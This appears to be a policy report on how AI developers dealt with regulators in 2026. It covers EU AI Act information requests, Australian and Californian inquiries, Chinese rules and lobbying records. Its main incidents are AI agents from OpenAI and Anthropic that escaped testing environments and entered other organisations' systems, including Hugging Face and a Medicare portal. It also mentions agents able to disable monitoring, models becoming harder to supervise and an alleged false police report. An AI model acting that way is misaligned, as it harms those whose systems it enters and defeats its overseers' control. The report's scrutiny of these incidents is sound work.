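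In May 2026, OpenAI volunteered to give the EU access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, the model it had held back, had not yet led to access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, after the EU had sought it for months.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have broken any rule by waiting. Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory only once the Commission's full powers took effect in August, according to Agence Europe, and a Commission spokesperson avoided saying whether it had requested the model. There was also a security argument for caution. A dangerous model becomes easier to steal as more organisations hold it, and the Commission had not decided which EU bodies would receive OpenAI's model. But Britain's AI Security Institute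 had already tested Mythos directly, so Anthropic was evidently willing to give some governments access.

### The first formal requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them about three weeks later to request information from AI developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because by 26 August Virkkunen had told Euractiv about the requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) and a Commission spokesman had confirmed them to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

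One set of requests concerned safety and security. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, asked developers of some of the most advanced models:

- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

Virkkunen said not every provider received these questions, because the Office had already been in close contact with some. She did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether refusing to sign the code made a company more likely to receive the questions.

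The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The template for that summary asks for general information about the model and a list of data sources, such as public datasets, scraped websites and user data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template asks for less detail on some sources to protect trade secrets. Many developers had still published only a cursory summary or none.

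This is probably the clearest sign of non-compliance in Europe so far, because anyone can check whether a summary exists. But it doesn't prove that more than 30 companies broke the law, because models that were on the EU market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027, and the Commission has not said which models it asked about. Some of the requests went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

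### Did companies have to answer?

Lawyers' descriptions of the August requests seem to conflict. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls such requests formal and legally binding. Mondaq also explains that, in the Commission's supervision of certain AI systems, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request but risks a fine for a misleading answer.

That option doesn't seem to extend to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's power to question them comes from Article 91. The penalty clause, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and makes no exception for simple ones. Euractiv likewise says that companies are legally obliged to answer, but adds that the Commission would have to repeat an unanswered request before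 it could fine a company for not answering. The requests therefore seem to have been compulsory, even though they were called "simple".

No company has tested this. Virkkunen said on 9 November that every company had replied and that the Office was analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were thorough or evasive.

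### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission then singled out the two companies whose AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations during the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say that both companies told them about the incidents before making them public |
| By 9 October | The Commission asks both companies for information after the attacks |
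| 6 November | It sends both companies further, more specific questions |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that it plans to open formal proceedings against both |

The companies' record on reporting is mixed. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official who confirmed the early warnings. Virkkunen also said in November that both companies had filed incident reports. But she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked complete information, partly because developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She was describing the industry as well as these two companies. If she is right, some of the gaps come from poor monitoring, which is arguably worse than late reporting.

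According to Euronews, as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The November questions covered how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

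A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing Anthropic's and OpenAI's replies. This was not yet an investigation in the legal sense, although several news outlets had been calling it one since October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

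Formal proceedings would put much more pressure on the companies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company that receives preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market on an initial finding that the provider broke the Act. For its own evaluations, it can demand all the access that a developer's employees have and make the developer switch off logs that would show what the regulators looked at, which goes far beyond what OpenAI's voluntary programme for outside assessors allows. The Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months.

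The Commission may not be able to make full use of such access. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain also argued, in an open letter it co-wrote, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations. The EU also faces political pressure. President Trump threatened it with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

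### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Commission may not have the power to punish the companies for these incidents. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of an AI model before its provider places it on the market. Some lawyers conclude from this that the Act doesn't apply to agents that escaped during a test.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model. The Act does apply if the model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

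That argument has some intuitive appeal, because the exclusion exists to protect research and a company under attack is not part of anyone's research. But it would be odd for the Act to apply only after an escape, because it then couldn't require the developer to build a secure test environment, which is the most important precaution. The exclusion has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

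The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

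The lawyers could answer that Article 55 applies only to models the Act covers, and that an unreleased model isn't covered yet. The wording of Article 2 strongly supports this argument, at least for a model that never reaches the market. The argument is weaker for a model that the company later releases in Europe, since the word "development" would mean very little if the company never had to account for the development period. It is weaker still if the model in the test was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on sale. The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved in each incident, one of the questions the Commission asked in November.

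The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final decision, since it can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions without waiting for this dispute to be settled, but they can still raise it later.

### Italy and ChatGPT

European regulators have been using older laws against AI companies for longer, and those cases give a better idea of how such disputes end. In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after publishing clearer information about its use of personal data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check.

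The Garante kept investigating. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough with users, had failed to report a data breach, and had no proper system for checking users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy over the relevant period, and appealed.

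A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. Courts can annul fines for procedural reasons, so the annulment alone doesn't establish that OpenAI's training on Italians' data was lawful, but the Garante's findings can no longer serve as proof that OpenAI broke the law. The Garante took nearly two years to impose the fine, whereas its emergency order led OpenAI to change the product within about four weeks.

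### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people and post them on X, a social network with the same owner. Some of the images appeared to show children. The companies first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this merely turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. In mid-January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

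By then several authorities had started to act:

- The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts.
- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened one under the Online Safety Act.
- Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry in February under EU privacy law.
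- French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices that month, in a criminal inquiry that they had widened to include Grok. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political.

In March 2026, an Amsterdam court reportedly ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from producing nude images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day they failed to comply. The European Commission's investigation does not appear to have led to a decision by August.

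The most lasting result may be the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That percentage is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

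OpenAI withdrew its product from Italy until it could satisfy the regulator, while X kept Grok running and restricted it in stages as criticism grew. But OpenAI was under a direct legal order, and X at first was not.

### Registration and labelling in China

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The CAC had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025.

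To prepare for the assessment, a company tests its model against a national technical standard. It compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a list of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

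These numerical thresholds are clearer than most of those in Western safety frameworks, but they cover different risks. The first group of risks concerns political content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and others include discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still give useful help to someone planning a sophisticated cyberattack. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their test results, so outsiders can see that a company satisfied the regulator but can't check how well its model did.

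Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible or audible notice for users and a hidden marker in the file's metadata. Social platforms must check for these markers and flag content that seems to come from AI. DeepSeek announced that it had added the labels, and large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published matching rules for their users. These announcements show that the companies publicly accepted the requirement, but they are weak evidence of how much AI content actually carries a label, because people can crop out a notice or strip a file's metadata.

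### Human-like AI services

China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 gives a good idea of its concerns. It would have made companies:

- remind users that they were talking to a machine, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use;
- step in when a user showed signs of dependence, with a person taking over if the user mentioned suicide;
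- get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child;
- carry out a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable humanlike custom AI agents in response to new rules, according to *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026), which the South China Morning Post published shortly before the deadline.

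Both companies complied promptly and perhaps did more than the rules required, since the rules regulate human-like services but do not ban them. Both earn most of their money elsewhere, so removing a feature may have been cheaper than monitoring millions of private conversations for signs of distress. Anthropic had made a similar choice when it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. A company that removes a service clearly complies, but regulators do not learn whether it could have run the service safely, and people who relied on the service lose it.

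Chinese developers have been less cooperative with regulators abroad. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they used Italians' personal data. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found that answer inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

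### Voluntary commitments in China

Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks, and support research on frontier safety.

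These promises overlap considerably with those that Western companies made to the White House in 2023, but they do not appear to include the risk thresholds or the promise to halt that companies agreed to in Seoul. The three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul missed its deadline for a safety framework, although writing one was possible. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework with risk thresholds in July 2025.

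There is little public evidence on whether the 17 companies kept their December 2024 commitments. DeepSeek is the best-documented case. It released its R1 model in January 2025, a few weeks after signing, and published detailed safety tests about eight months later, in September, alongside a paper in the journal *Nature*. The publication doesn't establish how much testing DeepSeek did before release.

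Later that month CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that in its own tests, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is an agency of a rival government and presented its results as a warning against Chinese AI, so an independent replication would be useful. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise, because it had committed to red-teaming its models but not to reaching any particular score.

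## Do developers cooperate when an incident is investigated?

Developers have cooperated with investigators only in part, and have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and when. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of tests in which their models got into other organisations' computer systems. But OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about one breach it had discovered, and California alleges that the company has refused to give investigators full details of the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has been open and constructive. No court has ruled on the dispute.

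### Who learned what, and when

In each incident, a developer was testing or training a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, and the model entered or attacked someone else's systems, although nobody at the company meant it to.

| Case | Date of event (2026) | Company knew | Affected party told | Authority told | Made public | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack itself and told OpenAI | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | Hugging Face |
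| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September (same e-mail) | About 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI and US government websites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Late September | OpenAI, apparently |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | European Commission, before Anthropic's announcement | 30 July | Anthropic |

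The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. If Commission officials are right that both companies told them before going public, OpenAI must have told them very quickly.

The table has no row for Google or Meta. Both are among the five developers that four non-profits sued in November. The first paragraph of their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists four incidents, but the press reports it cites attribute all four to models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In one, an Anthropic model allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

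In OpenAI's two best-documented cases, somebody else told the public first, but for different reasons. OpenAI failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face for a week, and noticed only after Hugging Face had raised the alarm. It went public a day after it worked out that its agents were probably responsible. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for at least ten days before it told anyone in Australia.

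### The Medicare breach

On 18 June an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model got into a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached statistics that the government had not published. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time and that the agent was searching for answers. OpenAI says the agent did not access personal health records or other sensitive data.

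OpenAI found out about the breach in August, when it reviewed its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it e-mailed the Australian government at a publicly listed address, which KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes as a generic inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach about two weeks later and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that e-mails and texts reveal delays in Canberra, so the government may have lost time too.

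The agent got in 84 days before OpenAI sent its e-mail. OpenAI did not know about the breach for at least the first 44 days, and it knew for 10 to 40 days before sending the e-mail, depending on when in August it found out. Slow detection therefore accounts for more of the gap than slow notification, although the slow notification is harder to excuse.

For comparison, the EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Even if OpenAI learned of the breach on August 31, it took twice that long to notify Australia. However, the code doesn't govern notices to Australia, and a breach involving unpublished statistics might not count as serious.

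OpenAI had apologised publicly by 29 September, when SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI. Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon flew from the United States and opened his evidence on 6 October with another apology, and he told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough".

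A committee member asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which he agreed was a mistake. That explains why OpenAI used a generic inbox better than it explains why it waited. Kwon also said OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests the company was trying to understand the breach before reporting it. That is reasonable for a day or two, but not for weeks.

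Kwon also described what had changed:

- OpenAI now notifies an affected organisation at once, even if it doesn't fully understand what happened, and then sends regular updates.
- It monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.
- It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

A week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is a large improvement and the best evidence of change, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny in Australia that week, and the account comes from Kwon. The review back to November 2025 is a better test because it could find old breaches that nobody else has noticed.

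Kwon said OpenAI would support a law that made companies disclose such incidents, because it would set "clear expectations". He described the company's notices as voluntary and said it had been trying to devise its own standard for them. A legal duty to notify a named recipient by a deadline would have left little room for the mistakes he admitted, but it wouldn't have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach.

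Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. This was more useful than a simple denial because the committee learned what Anthropic had checked. But Anthropic searched its own records, and the committee had no independent way to check how likely the search was to catch a breach.

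Australia has since set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches and is considering further regulation.

### California's lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and how it had responded, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

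About seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the two claims.

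California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely.

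To support the claim that OpenAI made misleading statements, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it deliberately ran its experiments without the protections it builds into released products. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

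The missing protections are weak evidence by themselves, since even government testers ask for models with safeguards removed. The allegation about warning signs is much more serious. OpenAI could hardly call the attack an unforeseeable accident if staff saw the signs and carried on, and its claims about constant oversight look doubtful if nobody saw them.

OpenAI could respond to the nuisance claim by arguing that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that the danger has passed. The state responds that OpenAI is developing far more capable models and that more incidents have become known since July.

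### The 80 incidents

California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the office has also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". These descriptions aren't equivalent, and International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The total doesn't show how serious each case was. Some may be nearly as serious as the Hugging Face attack, while others may involve an agent that briefly went somewhere it shouldn't have.

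OpenAI would dispute the state's description of at least one target. In its complaint, the state refers to "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If that means Medicare, it is hard to reconcile with KBC's description of a portal holding "non-sensitive" data, or with OpenAI's statement that no sensitive data were accessed. The agent had no permission to access the portal, whether or not the data were sensitive.

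California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the company has not answered its "detailed questions".

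The state's account suggests that OpenAI gave it something useful, since the figure of over 80 came from OpenAI. Some of the redactions may be justified, for example to protect a victim that hasn't yet fixed the flaw an agent used. That would be a reason to withhold technical details or share them under a confidentiality agreement, but not to withhold the dates of the incidents or the names of the organisations from a law enforcement agency.

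OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Associated Press also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and will continue to do so.

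Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't the only developer with this problem. Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems, and the non-profits are suing five companies. But other companies' incidents don't show whether OpenAI's assurances were true or whether it answered a subpoena properly. In his reported statement, Pusateri lists what OpenAI published and whom it notified, but he doesn't directly address the claim that it withheld details of other incidents.

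### Is this a case under SB 53?

Fairly strong evidence suggests that California did not sue OpenAI under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. International Business Times UK describes both claims and does not mention a breach of SB 53. *California v. OpenAI*, a guide to the case by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau, does not mention one either, and describes the suit as an unfair competition case rather than one under an AI statute.

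The state could still bring in SB 53 through its unfair competition claim. Its allegation that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies would fit. But those policies aren't necessarily part of OpenAI's published safety framework, and the state would have to show which rule OpenAI broke.

The penalties depend heavily on which law is used. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and he has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer reached by a misleading statement as a violation.

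The orders Bonta wants would probably cost OpenAI more than the penalties. Engadget reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he alleges were unlawful.

### Other suits and inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally over a different kind of harm on 1 June, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT addicted children, helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misrepresented its product as safe. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI replied that in two shootings the complaint describes, its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with law enforcement in both cases. By mid-November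 at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users.

Other states have asked about the Hugging Face attack without suing over it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a demand from a group of state attorneys general. It misleadingly says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which the company was still testing. The difference matters because many legal duties begin only when a company releases a model.

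An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the attack in early September. Neither the FTC nor Hawley appears to have published findings, so there is little public evidence of how well the companies have cooperated.

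### Can a published report replace answers to an investigator?

OpenAI relies heavily on its publications in its defence, and they are valuable. On 26 August, about five weeks after disclosing its role in the attack, the company released its technical report, and METR and Redwood published their findings the same day. Victims, rivals and regulators in every country could read the report and the findings. Answers to a subpoena often stay confidential, so they may do less to help other developers prevent a similar attack.

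But a company that publishes voluntarily chooses which incidents to write about. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, the same month it published its report on Hugging Face, but Australians first heard about the breach from their prime minister about four weeks after that report. OpenAI may have found the breach only in the last days of August, after it had finished the report. Even so, a reader who took the report as evidence that OpenAI was being fully open would have been wrong by 10 September at the latest, when the company told the Australian government about the breach but not the public.

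A report can also leave out facts about the incident it covers. Engadget noted in November that outsiders still didn't know exactly which models had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had said only that they included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. The European Commission has had to ask OpenAI which models were involved.

California mainly wants to know whether OpenAI's staff had reason to expect the attack and tested the models anyway. Even a complete technical account wouldn't answer that. The best evidence would be messages and monitoring records from before 11 July. A report that OpenAI wrote afterwards, with its reputation at stake, can't replace them. METR's investigation was independent, but its title describes a brief investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", not of management's decisions.

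The best argument on OpenAI's side is that investigators may discourage companies from publishing at all. Bonta's complaint uses several of the company's own disclosures against it, including its October admission that its agents could disable monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A company that saw this might reasonably publish less next time. This is a real drawback and a reason to give companies some credit for prompt disclosure, but it doesn't justify letting them choose which of an investigator's questions to answer.

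OpenAI could settle much of the dispute over its cooperation by giving the Attorney General a confidential list of the 80 or so incidents. The list would include when each incident happened, when OpenAI discovered it, which systems the agents reached and whom OpenAI told.

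## Do developers lobby for the regulation they say they want?

Anthropic mostly lobbies for the regulation it says it wants. OpenAI has publicly asked for strict rules since 2023, but until 2025 it tried to soften or escape the main laws governments proposed. In 2026 it began to support state laws and asked California to make its own law tougher. Google and Meta have opposed most of the main bills, often through trade associations, and xAI has rarely taken a public position.

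### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke licences. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had asked the EU for lighter rules. Time had obtained documents showing this from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

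OpenAI staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the staff worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though people could put it to high-risk uses. In the paper, OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work.

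OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made.

The documents don't show OpenAI asking for weaker rules in Brussels at the same time as it asked for licences in Washington, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, and the only record from 2023 that Perrigo describes is of a March meeting where OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. OpenAI told Time that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the Act had changed substantially since.

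Altman's own statements are harder to reconcile. In the same month that he endorsed licensing in his Senate testimony, he told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the EU AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he later withdrew the warning. In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This reversed his earlier position, since a licence is a form of government approval.

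### California's first bill

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that year. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI argued that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Two years later, OpenAI asked Congress to require third-party evaluations and incident reporting.

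Anthropic first raised concerns about key provisions of the bill and helped shape its final text. Amodei then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google and Meta opposed the bill, while xAI's Elon Musk supported it in a post on X.

### OpenAI's letter about state rules

SB 53 was much narrower. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, noted that most affected companies already published the required documents, though inconsistently.

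On 11 August 2025, while legislators were still working on the bill, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI.

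Lehane reasonably argued that overlapping rules can add costs without making anyone safer, and that federal testers have access to sensitive information that a state lacks. But under his proposal, OpenAI could have met California's requirements with commitments it was making anyway. Transformer noted that the EU code doesn't oblige companies to publish their frameworks in full, which is one of SB 53's main requirements. Lehane's wording would also have allowed a company to sign the code, ignore it, and still count as compliant in California.

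Sources disagree about whether OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that it had. The Future of Life Institute lists the company as having no public stance. Lehane's letter does not name the bill, and the summary in *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, does not mention OpenAI supporting or opposing it.

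On this evidence, OpenAI sought an exemption for companies like itself and did not openly try to defeat the bill. If California had agreed, the practical result for OpenAI would have been much the same as if the bill had failed. The committee's description of the September bill contains no such exemption.

Opponents as a whole did win large concessions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

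- they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- they raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- they narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- they let companies send assessments of internal use to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

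The change to incident reporting helps explain why the state later decided that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold. The committee doesn't attribute any of the changes to a particular company.

### OpenAI's change of position in August 2026

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed its role in that attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development and prompt written notice to organisations whose security a model had breached.

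The attack is a better explanation for OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 than for its decision to support the law, which it had accepted before it knew about the attack. On 15 July, five days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, Lehane (2026) praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but warned states against "policy creep" beyond it. By 9 September, he was arguing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* calls the overall shift a change of emphasis, since OpenAI had never formally opposed SB 53 by name.

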